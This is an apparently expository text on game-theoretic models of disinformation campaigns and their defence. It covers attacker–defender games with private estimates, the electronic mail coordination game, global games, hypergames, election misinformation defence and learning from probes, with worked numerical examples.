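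The direction of the change also depends on the costs. Suppose defending costs 0.2 instead of 0.1. The defender is then indifferent only if 80 per cent of the attackers launch. If she alone is unsure, with a spread of 0.2, the marginal attacker has an estimate of 0.33, and defence falls from 0.667 to 0.182. With a spread of 0.4 she never defends, because even without any defence only 69 per cent of the attackers would launch, which is below the 80 per cent needed to justify her cost. So a defender who is less sure of the attacker's estimate should spend more where launches are normally rare and less where they are normally common.

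### Who gains from the doubt

When the estimates are known, the attacker expects to earn nothing, because the defender leaves him indifferent between launching and holding back. Sagduyu and colleagues also find a zero payoff for their attacker wherever the players randomise. If only the defender is unsure of the other side's estimate, the attacker expects to earn 0.020 on average when the spread is 0.2 and 0.036 when it is 0.4. Only attackers with estimates above the cutoff gain, because the level of defence is just enough to deter an attacker at the cutoff.

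The defender's own doubt does not raise her expected loss in this example. It stays at 0.200 because she is indifferent between acting and doing nothing, and doing nothing leaves her facing the same 40 per cent risk of a launch. Her expected loss does rise when the attacker is unsure of her estimate. Averaged over her possible estimates, it is 0.210 with a spread of 0.2 and 0.224 with a spread of 0.4.

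Keeping her estimate private hurts the defender. If the attacker could read it, he would launch with probability 0.2/q_D, and her expected loss would be exactly 0.200 for any estimate in the narrower range. An alarmed defender would face fewer launches and a relaxed one would face more. She can't easily get this benefit by announcing her estimate, because every defender, however relaxed, would rather the attacker thought she was alarmed.

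Doubt about the opponent's estimate does not reduce the attacker's payoff here, because it was already zero. It can reduce his payoff when there are several targets and he may pick the wrong one. *Two-Player Incomplete Games of Resilient Multiagent Systems* (Nugraha, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who jams links in a network whose members are trying to reach agreement, and a defender who can spend resources to make some links immune. Each knows its own cost per link but only that the other's is one of two values. The attacker can waste resources on links that the defender has protected, and may fail to prevent agreement even though he has enough resources to do so.

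### What happens when campaigns become more expensive

A government can try to deter campaigns by raising their cost, for example by making platforms check the identity of new accounts. The known and private versions of the game make quite different predictions about whether this works. The table keeps all other numbers as before and sets the spread on both sides to either 0 or 0.2.

| Cost of launching | Known estimates: launch, y | Known estimates: defence, x | Spread 0.2: launch, y | Spread 0.2: defence, x |
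|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0.604 | 0.922 |
| 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.474 | 0.696 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.372 | 0.404 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.226 |

With known estimates, raising the attacker's cost from 0.30 to 0.40 doesn't reduce launches, because the defender defends less often, by just enough to keep launching as attractive as before. The frequency of launches changes with the attacker's cost only at two thresholds. He always launches when the cost is below 0.225, because a campaign is worthwhile even against certain defence, and never launches when it is above 0.45, because a campaign isn't worthwhile even with no defence. Sagduyu and colleagues also report similar sharp transitions when the cost of attacking is close to a threshold.

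When estimates are private, the probability of a launch has no jumps as the attacker's cost rises. At a cost of 0.46 the average attacker would not launch, but some attackers have estimates as high as 0.65, and about a third of all possible attackers still launch. Raising the cost from 0.30 to 0.40 cuts the probability of a launch from 0.474 to 0.372. The defender still defends less as the cost rises, but not enough to cancel the effect, because she no longer has to leave one particular attacker indifferent. If she has real doubt about the attacker's estimate, the known-estimate version is a poor guide to whether she should raise the attacker's cost, because it makes doing so look useless over most of the range of costs and completely effective just beyond it.

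### Why there is only one equilibrium

These comparisons are meaningful because the game has only one equilibrium for each spread. The equilibrium is unique because more defence discourages launches, while more launches encourage defence.

To see that the equilibrium is unique, suppose there were two, and the second had more defence than the first. The attacker's cutoff would be higher in the second, so he would launch no more often than in the first. But the defender has no reason to defend more often unless the attacker launches more often, which is a contradiction. Both equilibria must therefore have the same level of defence, x, which determines the attacker's cutoff and so y. The argument covers all strategies, not only cutoffs, because in this game a cutoff is the best reply to anything the other side might do.

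An action is a *strategic substitute* if a player does less of it when the other does more, and a *strategic complement* if the player does more of it. *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes* (Monaco and Sabarwal, 2012) gives crime and policing as a standard example of a game with both, since stricter enforcement lowers crime and more crime leads to stricter enforcement. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) studies firms that can pay to learn more about their own profits before deciding whether to enter a market. There too, the best-reply curves of two players with opposite incentives slope in opposite directions and cross only once.

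A unique equilibrium is harder to guarantee when each side wants to match the other's behaviour. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's games, each country wants to be aggressive if it expects aggression from the other, so both best-response curves slope upwards and can cross several times. They rule this out by requiring that each country's cutoff move no more than one for one with the other's. This holds if the two countries' levels of hostility are independent and spread out widely enough. The launch-and-defend game does not require a minimum amount of doubt for its equilibrium to be unique.

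Players won't necessarily find a unique equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose the contest is repeated many times, and each side responds to how often the other acted in the previous round. With a spread of 0.2 and defence starting at 0.67, the defence probability would go to 0.75, then 0.57, 0.88 and 0.01. The swings grow because each side overreacts to the other. The equilibrium figures apply to players who work out the whole situation in advance or adjust much more cautiously.

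### Why a mixed equilibrium needs no dice

A well-known weakness of the equilibrium with known estimates is that it requires the defender to randomise, and governments don't seem to choose policies by lottery. It also isn't clear why a defender who finds both options equally good should choose the one probability that leaves the attacker indifferent. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* avoids the problem by allowing the defender only definite choices, on the grounds that its network administrators would find randomised responses hard to carry out.

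In 1973 Harsanyi instead proposed that the payoffs in a simple model are only approximately right, and that every player also has small private reasons for leaning one way or the other. He proved what is now called the *purification theorem*: in almost all games with finitely many players and actions, any mixed equilibrium is the limit, as these private disturbances to payoffs shrink to zero, of equilibria in which nearly every type has a single best action. The disturbances must be independent between players.

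In the launch-and-defend game with a spread of 0.01, for example, only attackers with estimates above about 0.452 launch, and only defenders with estimates above about 0.497 defend. Neither side randomises, yet x is 0.672 and y is 0.403, close to the 0.667 and 0.400 of the game with known estimates. A smaller spread brings them closer still. Each side appears to randomise because its opponent can't see its private estimate.

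The figures converge because the cutoff must lie inside the attacker's range, since some attackers launch and some don't. At this spread, the range runs from 0.44 to 0.46. Each cutoff corresponds to one level of defence, so the level of defence must lie between 0.636 and 0.696. As the range shrinks to the single point 0.45, the level of defence must approach 0.667. This limit doesn't depend on the estimates being uniformly distributed, although the shape of the distribution does affect the results at larger spreads.

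Independence matters because, if the two sides' private estimates are almost identical, even tiny doubts can change the prediction altogether. In games with several moves, some mixed equilibria also can't be reached as limits as the doubts shrink to zero. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add independent disturbances to the payoffs at every possible end of such a game, and use them to work out what a player should infer after a move that the equilibrium rules out.

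*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* offers another reading of mixed strategies, in which the private information is a probability, as it is here. A player's type is the probability he assigns to his opponent having discovered his strategy. This preserves an older argument for randomising, to keep the opponent guessing. A defender who suspects a leak in her ministry has a reason to be unpredictable even if she has a clear view of the odds.

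Purification justifies using the simple game when the doubts are small, but it doesn't establish whether they are. Baliga and Sjöström argue that uncertainty about the other side's payoffs can be large in real conflicts, and they deliberately look beyond small disturbances. In the example, a spread of 0.4 gives a launch probability of 0.512, more than a quarter higher than the 0.400 in the known-estimate game, so a defender who used the simpler model would underestimate the threat.

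### What the independence assumption leaves out

For simplicity, the example treats the two estimates as independent. The attacker learns nothing about the defender's estimate from his own, and the defender has no reason to revise hers when he launches a campaign. In effect, each estimate is a private payoff, like a preference for launching or preventing campaigns. If both sides based their estimates on signals about the same event, a launch would be evidence that the campaign could succeed, as it was for the defender in the signal game.

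The two sides in the example also have no common prior about the event, because their possible estimates have different averages, 0.45 and 0.5. They do agree on the ranges from which the estimates come, which is enough to calculate the equilibrium. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that cutoff equilibria can exist even when players' beliefs about each other come from different priors. In the paper's example, two players each decide whether to contribute, and the proof requires that a player's belief about the other not change too much with his own type.

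That requirement matters whenever estimates are related. Suppose an attacker with an estimate of 0.45 is sure the defender will not defend, while one with an estimate of 0.55 is sure the defender is alarmed too and will defend. The less confident attacker expects to gain 0.15 and the more confident one to lose 0.025, so only the less confident one launches. Baliga and Sjöström point out the same problem in their game, where a very hostile country may hold back when a milder one would not if hostility is strongly correlated and a clash is very damaging.

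Cutoff strategies can still form an equilibrium when the types are related, as in the game of Miehling and colleagues, where the attacker has one private sample from the uncertain target. In equilibrium, for some of his prior beliefs, the attacker attacks that target only if the sample is a success, and the defender protects it only if its success rate is above one half. If the penalty for attacking a defended target is large enough, no such pure-strategy equilibrium exists, because committing to either target becomes too risky for the attacker.

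## Can a small doubt about the other side's beliefs overturn the prediction?

In the launch-and-defend game, extra doubt about the other side's estimate changed behaviour gradually. Defenders who depend on one another can react much more sharply to such doubt. Suppose two platforms, A and B, each host half of a network of fake accounts. If both remove their half, the campaign collapses and each platform gains 0.4. If only one does, the campaign continues on the other platform, and the one that acted loses 0.6 because its users complain.

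| | B removes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A removes | A 0.4, B 0.4 | A −0.6, B 0 |
| A waits | A 0, B −0.6 | A 0, B 0 |

Removal is worthwhile for a platform only if it believes the other is at least 60% likely to remove too. When both know these payoffs, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both remove and one where both wait. This is a *coordination game*, because each player wants to match the other.

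### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a game about electronic mail to show that a small doubt can prevent coordination. The payoffs here come from Weinstein and Yildiz's version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. At the start, the accounts are equally likely to be fake or to belong to real activists. If they are real, every payoff from removal is 0.8 lower, so each platform loses 0.4 if they remove the accounts together, and a platform that removes them alone loses 1.4.

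Only A can find out which is true. If the accounts are fake, A's computer automatically emails B. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. On average, 99 messages get through first. Each platform then makes its choice, knowing only which messages it has received.

If A finds that the accounts are real, it waits, because removal would cost it at least 0.4 whatever B did.

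Suppose B has received nothing. Either the accounts are real, which had a probability of 0.5, or they are fake and A's email got lost, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. B is therefore 99 per cent sure that the accounts are real and that A is waiting, so B waits too.

Suppose A has found fake accounts and emailed B but has received no confirmation. Either the email got lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The probability that B received nothing, and so waits, is therefore 0.0100/0.0199, or 0.5025. Even if B would certainly act after receiving the email, removing the accounts is worth only 0.4 − 0.5025, or about −0.10, to A, so A waits even though it knows the accounts are fake.

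B faces the same odds if it has received the email and confirmed it but heard nothing more. There is a 0.5025 chance that its confirmation was lost, which would leave A waiting, so B waits as well. The argument repeats at every later stage, because an unanswered message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than its reply, so neither platform can ever be 60 per cent sure that the other will act. After a hundred messages, both platforms know the accounts are fake, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, but neither acts.

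The result depends on the payoffs. If joint removal were worth 0.7 and lone removal lost only 0.3, A could act after sending a single email, since its expected payoff, 0.7 − 0.5025, would be positive. Lost messages prevent coordination only when a platform needs to be at least half sure of its partner. According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together, as allied governments might in overlapping small groups.

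### When near-common knowledge is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, worked out what kind of near-certainty the players need. A player *p-believes* something if he gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is *common p-belief* if both players p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on. They proved that for every *strict* equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing his action alone, there is some p below 1 such that the players can still play it whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, notes that the result does not require a common prior.

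For joint removal, p is 0.6. The emails never produce common 0.6-belief that the accounts are fake, because each platform thinks there is only a 0.4975 probability that the other received its last message.

A single alert sent to both platforms can support coordination better than a hundred confirmations. Suppose a trusted monitoring centre investigates instead of A. If the accounts are fake, it sends the same alert to both platforms, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of missing it. When both have read it, each is 95 per cent sure that the other has too, so they have common 0.95-belief that the accounts are fake. Removal is then worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to a platform that expects the other to act on the alert. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Coordination is possible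 if messages fail rarely enough. The limit depends on the payoffs, and in this example each platform could miss up to 40 per cent of alerts.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that more information can also destroy common belief. Suppose the platforms start out 99 per cent sure that the accounts are fake, and neither can learn anything more. Their shared 99 per cent is common belief, and joint removal is worth 0.392 to each on average. If A then investigates and the automatic emails start, B may again hear nothing. In that case B thinks the accounts are about equally likely to be real or fake, so it waits, and the rest of the chain follows as before. The platforms would do better to remove the accounts before investigating.

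Common p-belief also limits how far two sides can disagree. Morris shows that if two sides share a prior and have common p-belief that one assigns an event probability x and the other assigns it y, then x and y differ by at most 2(1 − p), or 0.10 when p is 0.95. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove a more general form of this limit.

### How a little noise selects one equilibrium

Monderer and Samet's theorem shows that joint removal can be an equilibrium, but both platforms waiting is also an equilibrium. The theory of *global games* gives a reason to expect one rather than the other. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) assumes that the payoffs are random and that each player observes them with a small private error.

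Let θ be each platform's gain from joint removal, and θ − 1 its payoff from acting alone. If both platforms know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, joint removal and joint waiting are both equilibria. Now suppose each platform has its own estimate of θ, with a normally distributed error. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, treat all values of θ as equally likely at the start, which is a convenient idealisation.

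A platform with an estimate below 0 waits, since it expects to lose even if the other acts. One with an estimate just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other platform's estimate is below 0 and that it will therefore wait, so the gain is too small to justify the risk. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, every platform with an estimate below 0.15 waits. Since both can work this out, those with estimates up to 0.25 wait too, then those up to 0.31, and so on. The same argument applies from the other end. Removal is worthwhile for a platform with an estimate above 1 even if the other waits, and the threshold for removal then falls to 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and so on. The two sequences converge on 0.5.

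A platform whose estimate equals the shared cutoff k thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, whatever the size of the error. So it expects k − 1/2 from removal, which is zero at the meeting point, k = 0.5. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that, for games with two players and two actions each, vanishing errors always select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, each player then chooses the action that is best if the other is equally likely to take either action. At θ = 0.4, platforms with very accurate estimates will therefore almost certainly wait, although each would gain 0.4 if both acted.

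With many platforms, Morris and Shin's rule is that each should choose as if the share of others who act were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose a campaign collapses if at least a share m of platforms remove it. Removal costs each platform 1, and those that take part in a successful removal gain 2.5. Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of m. By the rule, the chance that enough others act is 1 − m, so a platform acts if 2.5(1 − m) exceeds 1, which means m is below 0.6. If the campaign would collapse only when 80 per cent of them acted, nobody would act, even though each would gain 1.5 after costs if they all did.

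A public report can shift the cutoff, because it tells each platform something about what the other thinks. Weinstein and Yildiz, drawing on Morris and Shin, give an example in which both players see a public estimate y as well as their private ones. Both kinds of estimate become very accurate, but the private ones do so much faster. In the limit, the cutoff k solves

k = Φ(√π (k − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If y is 0.6, the cutoff falls to 0.29, and if y is 0.4 it rises to 0.71. Two platforms whose private estimates are both 0.4 would act on the first report and wait on the second. They have almost no use for the report as evidence about θ, but a platform that estimates 0.4 and reads 0.6 has reason to think the other's estimate is higher than its own.

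### Doubts that can select any outcome

The mail game can also be reversed so that both platforms always remove the accounts. Suppose the accounts, instead of possibly belonging to real activists, might be so harmful that removing them is worth 1.2 to each platform if both do it and 0.2 to a platform that does it alone. Suppose also that messages get lost half the time, as in Weinstein and Yildiz's version. When B hears nothing, it is two thirds sure that the accounts are the very harmful kind and that A is removing them, so B removes them too. When A gets no confirmation, it is two thirds sure that B has heard nothing and is therefore removing them. Removal is then worth at least 0.4 − 1/3 to A, which is positive, and the same argument applies at every later stage.

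Both platforms always wait if the accounts could belong to real activists, even when messages are lost at the same rate. After twenty messages, the platforms in either version know that the accounts are fake and that joint removal is worth 0.4. Each also knows that the other knows this, and so on for about twenty levels. The platforms still behave in opposite ways in the two versions because one version initially allowed for real activists, a possibility that both platforms ruled out early in the exchange.

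Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that this happens very generally. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives when players repeatedly discard any action that isn't a best reply to some belief about the actions still left. In any game with finitely many types, if a type has several rationalizable actions, then for each of those actions and any chosen level of beliefs, there is another type with almost the same beliefs up to that level for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes to the new type's beliefs. If the original type has only one rationalizable action, small changes in its beliefs don't change that action.

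The proof builds the new type from the top of the hierarchy down. If removal is rationalizable for A, it is a best reply to some belief about what B will do, such as a 0.7 chance that B removes. The proof replaces the type of B that might remove with one whose payoffs make removal best whatever happens, and the type that might wait with one for whom waiting is always best. A's estimate of the facts hasn't changed, but each type of B now has only one rational action, so A must remove. Repeating the step pushes the change to higher levels of belief.

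This means that a prediction stronger than "some rationalizable action" depends on beliefs nobody could measure. The theorem assumes richness, meaning that for every action, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever the opponent does. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this requires giving up all common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. With two platforms, both would have to take seriously, at some level of belief, that removal might be worthwhile even if the other platform does not do it.

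Another way to limit the theorem is to require that the unusual payoffs were improbable from the beginning. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that doubts can then make waiting the prediction in the θ = 0.4 game, but not removal. The reversed mail game, for example, produces removal only if more than a third of messages get lost, because otherwise a platform that hears nothing back can't be 60 per cent sure that the other platform is acting. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations have no beginning in this sense, since Harsanyi's lottery is only a modelling device.

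### One attacker against one defender

The prediction for the launch-and-defend game is much more robust, provided that strange types are rare. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proved, as Morris and Shin's survey reports, that if a game has only one *correlated equilibrium*, that equilibrium is robust to small doubts. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. Any equilibrium of a slightly altered game produces behaviour that is almost a correlated equilibrium of the original game, so if the original has only one, that behaviour must be close to it.

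With known estimates, the launch-and-defend game has only one correlated equilibrium, the mixed equilibrium calculated earlier. Suppose the attacker knows there is a 1 per cent chance that the defender is a minister who would always defend. The other defenders then defend 66.3 per cent of the time instead of 66.7, and the overall rates of defence and launches stay exactly the same. The platforms' choices, however, are strategic complements, so one platform's hesitation gives the other a reason to hesitate too.

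A single defender can still choose the wrong action if she misjudges what the attacker thinks of her. Suppose, as before, that her estimate is 0.5 and she is sure that his is 0.45. If she also believes that he takes her for the minister who always defends, she expects him to hold back, so she should save her money. If she believes that he thinks she has no budget, she expects him to launch, so she should defend. Her estimate and her belief about his are the same in both cases. Both of her actions are therefore rationalizable, so Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem applies to her as well. Unlike in the previous example, the attacker must be nearly certain of something false, which can't happen often if both sides start from a common prior.

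The coordination problem seems more pressing for a government deciding where to spend. When two platforms need each other, an attacker may only have to make each doubt that the other will act, for example by spreading word that one of them is about to withdraw. He doesn't have to convince either that his accounts are genuine. A shared alert, or a joint announcement that everyone knows everyone has seen, counters this better than more private assurances.

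### When the players misperceive the game itself

In all these models, the players are unsure about payoffs or beliefs but agree on what game they are playing. A *hypergame* drops that assumption by giving each player a subjective game, which may differ from the opponent's. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines hypergames with Bayesian types. In moving target defence, the defender of a computer network keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

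The defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and the attacker sees her plan before choosing his own. She knows how the system is configured, while he has one of several mistaken or vague perceptions of it, and she knows only the probability of each. He also believes that she is playing the same game as he is. In what Zhang and colleagues call a *hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each side's plan is a best reply given its own understanding of the game. Neither side sees the other do anything unexpected, so neither has reason to suspect that its understanding is wrong.

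The robustness theorem covers a defender who has the wrong probabilities for the attacker's perceptions, perhaps because the attacker has tampered with her intelligence. Her equilibrium plan is still optimal under her mistaken probabilities if their absolute errors add up to less than some positive number ε, which depends on the players' payoffs. For example, if the true probabilities of three perceptions are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and she believes they are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the total error is 0.10, so the theorem applies if ε is greater than 0.10.

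Zhang and colleagues used computer simulations to test a separate condition for when the defender's best plan as first mover is also a hyper equilibrium. They generated 100 random games for each size, with five to ten targets and five to ten types of attacker. The plan was a hyper equilibrium in every game that met the condition, and the condition held in at least 75 per cent of the games where the plan was a hyper equilibrium. To test robustness, they also simulated an attack on a cloud computing system with three possible perceptions, in two settings with random payoffs. In most cases, slightly changing the probabilities did not change the defender's plan.

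This is encouraging for a government that knows its own public well but has only a rough idea of how a foreign state sees it. But two random settings are too few to establish how large ε usually is, and the theorem covers only errors in the defender's probabilities for what the attacker perceives, not errors in her view of what he thinks about her. In the simulations, some probabilities lay next to a boundary where a slight error would change her best plan, so a defender would need to work out how close she is to such a boundary before relying on the result.

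## What happens when one side knows more, or learns from what the other does?

An attacker may know things that the defender can only estimate. For example, a group that wants to sway an election may have bought detailed data on which voters are wavering, while the electoral commission has only national polls.

### Defending an election against a better-informed attacker

Bryan Wilder and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik worked out such a case in 2018, in *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation*. Their attacker places a false story on up to k_a advertising channels, and their defender protects up to k_d channels by labelling the story or answering it. Each channel reaches some of the voters. Let θ_v be 1 if voter v starts out supporting the candidate the attacker wants to defeat, and 0 otherwise. A story on channel u makes such a voter switch with probability p_uv, and protecting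 the channel immunises the voter with probability q_uv. If the attacker picks the channels S_a and the defender picks S_d, the expected number of voters who switch is

f(S_d, S_a) = Σ_v θ_v × ∏_{u in S_d} (1 − q_uv) × [1 − ∏_{u in S_a} (1 − p_uv)].

The first product is the chance that no protected channel immunises the voter, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one attacked channel persuades her. Suppose two attacked channels each have a 10 per cent chance of persuading a voter, and one protected channel has a 20 per cent chance of immunising her. She switches with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.152. The attacker wants f to be high and the defender wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum.

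In the version with unequal knowledge, the attacker sees every voter's θ_v, while the defender knows only the probability distribution D from which chance drew them. She looks for the randomised plan σ_d that solves

min over σ_d of E_{θ∼D} [ max over S_a of E_{S_d∼σ_d} f_θ(S_d, S_a) ],

where E stands for an average. For each possible electorate, the attacker finds the best channels to use against her plan. She averages his results over all the electorates she considers possible and picks the plan with the lowest average. If he knew as little as she does, he would have to choose one set of channels for all electorates at once. He can do no worse by choosing separately for each, and the difference is the value of his information.

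The value to the attacker of knowing how many voters in each channel are open to persuasion depends on how the voters' preferences are related. Suppose there are two channels with 100 voters each, and the attacker targets one while the defender protects one. A story persuades each open voter with probability 0.2, and protection always works. If each voter is open to persuasion with probability one half, independently of the others, each channel has about 50 open voters, give or take 5. An attacker who doesn't know the exact numbers expects 5 converts, because he targets the protected channel half the time. If only the attacker knows the numbers, he picks the channel with more open voters and expects 5.3. Now suppose one channel has 80 open voters and the other 20, and only the attacker knows which is which. He then expects 8 converts.

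The defender's problem is hard to solve directly because she can choose among an enormous number of sets of channels. The algorithm in the 2018 paper draws a sample of possible electorates and simulates a separate attacker for each one, who knows that electorate. Over many rounds, each attacker adjusts to what the defender has done so far, and she adjusts to the average of all the attackers. Her final plan is to pick at random from the plans she used in those rounds. Trial and error produced growing swings in the launch-and-defend game because each side reacted only to the previous round. In this algorithm, both sides respond to all previous rounds, and in a game of pure conflict their average strategies settle down.

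If each voter is on only one channel, this method can get as close to the best plan as the defender likes. If channels overlap, even approximating the best plan is computationally hard. The algorithm then guarantees that the attacker gets at most about twice what he would get against the best plan, but only if the defender's budget is multiplied by roughly the logarithm of the number of voters. With 500 voters, the defender would need more than six times the budget, so the guarantee is of little practical use by itself.

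The algorithm did much better in experiments. Wilder and Vorobeychik had no election data, so they used a Yahoo log of advertisers' bids on search phrases, treating the phrases as channels and the advertisers' accounts as voters. They averaged the results over 30 random samples of 100 channels and 500 voters, with persuasion and protection probabilities between 0 and 0.2. When both sides knew all the preferences, the defender's plan was on average within 6 per cent of the best possible one, with no extra budget. A moderate budget gave most of the benefit of defence. When the attacker used only a few channels, even heavy spending on defence achieved little, because the defender rarely protected those channels.

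The attacker gained almost nothing from his better information in these experiments, which surprised Wilder and Vorobeychik. A likely reason is that they drew each voter's preference at random, as in the first of the two-channel cases. The result may well not hold in a real electorate, where people who follow the same accounts often lean the same way.

In *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025), a challenger sends private signals to voters, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The 2018 model uses fixed persuasion probabilities instead of modelling this reasoning.

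### When good news is also a warning

In the election model, the attacker learns only about the voters. An attacker can also learn about what the defender knows, as in Miehling and colleagues' game with a single private sample, where only the defender knows the success rate p of the uncertain target. After the attacker sees his one draw, both sides choose a target at the same time, and he is penalised if they choose the same one.

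In a disinformation campaign, the known target could be a familiar topic and the uncertain target could be a new rumour. The government has confidential surveys showing how readily people would believe the rumour, while the attacker has run one pilot.

Suppose the uncertain target is worth 1 to the attacker when it succeeds and the known one is worth 0.5. The attacker initially treats every value of p, the uncertain target's chance of success, as equally likely. The defender guards the uncertain target when p is above one half and the known one otherwise. After one successful pilot, the attacker expects the uncertain target to yield 0.67 before any penalty for meeting the defender, and he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the defender is guarding it. With a penalty of 0.1, the uncertain target is worth 0.67 − 0.075, or 0.59, and the known one 0.5 − 0.025, or 0.475, so he attacks the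 uncertain target. With a penalty of 0.4, the values are 0.37 and 0.40, so he attacks the known one. By the same arithmetic, a failed pilot would lead him to attack the uncertain target at this higher penalty.

The defender's rule is a best reply only if the attacker follows his sample. She gains equally from catching him at either target, so she goes where he is more likely to be. His sample points him to the uncertain target with probability p. Once the penalty is above one third, he stops following the sample, so her rule is no longer a best reply, and either side could exploit any definite plan the other adopted.

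A small penalty can have the same effect on an attacker who has a lot of evidence. If his evidence is equivalent to 100 draws with 55 successes, he expects a payoff of 0.55 from the uncertain target. But he also thinks there is an 84 per cent chance that p is above one half and the defender knows it, so a penalty of 0.1 makes the known target slightly better.

Miehling and colleagues prove that the game has at most one equilibrium in pure strategies, which can take three forms. In one, the attacker follows his sample. In the other two, both sides always choose the same target, because the attacker's prior favours it so strongly that he would attack it even if he were certain to meet the defender there.

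### Blinding the other side

A side can also know more because it can corrupt the other's information. In *Deterrence games and the disruption of information*, Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser study a player who may secretly take a hostile step and an opponent who threatens to punish him for it. The opponent has to rely on imperfect intelligence about what he did. The player may be able to turn that intelligence into pure noise, and only he knows whether he can.

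Suppose her intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time. She gets 1 if he holds back and she leaves him alone, 0.5 if she punishes a real hostile act, 0.3 if she punishes him for nothing and 0 if he gets away with it. He gets 1 if he gets away with a hostile act, 0.7 if he holds back in peace, 0.4 if she punishes him anyway and 0 if she punishes him for a real one. The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities:

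| Chance that he can scramble | She punishes after an alarm | He acts, if he can scramble | He acts, if he cannot | He acts, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | – | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

As she becomes more suspicious that he can scramble her intelligence, she punishes more readily, and each kind of opponent becomes more cautious. Hostile acts still become more common in this example because more opponents can hide them. Her average payoff falls from 0.74 to 0.64. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser find that the ability to scramble helps the player who has it, but a higher probability that he has it tends to leave everyone worse off, including him.

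### Learning from a probe

A defender who sees some of what the attacker does before she has to choose can revise her estimate of him. Suppose she watches for probes, small test runs with a handful of fake accounts. She believes that 30 per cent of potential attackers are confident that a campaign would work. Confident attackers probe with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. Of 100 potential attackers, 24 are confident and probe, and 14 are not confident but probe anyway. After a probe, the chance that she faces a confident attacker is therefore

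24 / (24 + 14) = 0.63.

If she sees no probe, it is 6/62, or 0.10.

We can apply these figures to the launch-and-defend game, where launching costs 0.3, and defending costs 0.1 and halves the chance of success. The defender estimates that chance at 0.5, so she should defend if she thinks a launch is more than 40 per cent likely. If the confident attackers estimate the chance at 0.65, they always launch, and if the others estimate it at 0.25, they never do. She should then defend only after a probe. This cuts her average loss from 0.150 to 0.128, as long as the attackers don't know that she is watching.

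A confident attacker has a reason not to probe if doing so may trigger a defence. His expected payoff is 0.35 from an undefended campaign but only 0.025 from a defended one. Suppose a probe would improve his campaign by 0.05. If it is sure to trigger a defence, he would lose 0.325 to gain 0.05, so he doesn't probe. But if confident attackers never probed, a probe could come only from less confident attackers, so the defender would ignore it. Confident attackers could then probe safely.

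In the only stable outcome, confident attackers probe some of the time, with probability 0.31. The chance that an attacker who probes is confident is then exactly 0.4, which leaves the defender indifferent between defending and not defending. She defends after 15 per cent of probes, which lowers a confident attacker's average payoff by 0.05, exactly what he gains from probing. The other attackers keep probing for reasons such as keeping accounts active, and her response doesn't affect them because they won't launch.

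The defender's average loss is back at 0.150, so watching for probes no longer helps her, although it does stop the confident attackers from benefiting from their tests. A government that estimated the 0.8 and 0.2 from old cases would also overestimate how much it could learn from a probe, because the attackers in those cases had no reason to hide.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

This outcome is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, the standard solution for games in which players with private information move in turn. It gives each player a plan and a set of beliefs. Whatever a player observes, the rest of their plan must be the best one given their beliefs at that point. Those beliefs must follow from the players' plans by Bayes' rule whenever the plans give the observed move a positive probability.

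Bayes' rule gives no belief after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium, because it would divide zero by zero. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, allow any belief in that case. Suppose the unconfident attackers in the example gave up probing. In equilibrium, the confident ones would not probe either, because the government would believe that any probe came from a confident attacker and would defend. That belief is reasonable here, because only confident attackers could gain from probing. In other games, an equilibrium can depend on a far-fetched belief about a move that never happens, and theorists often reject the equilibrium for that reason.

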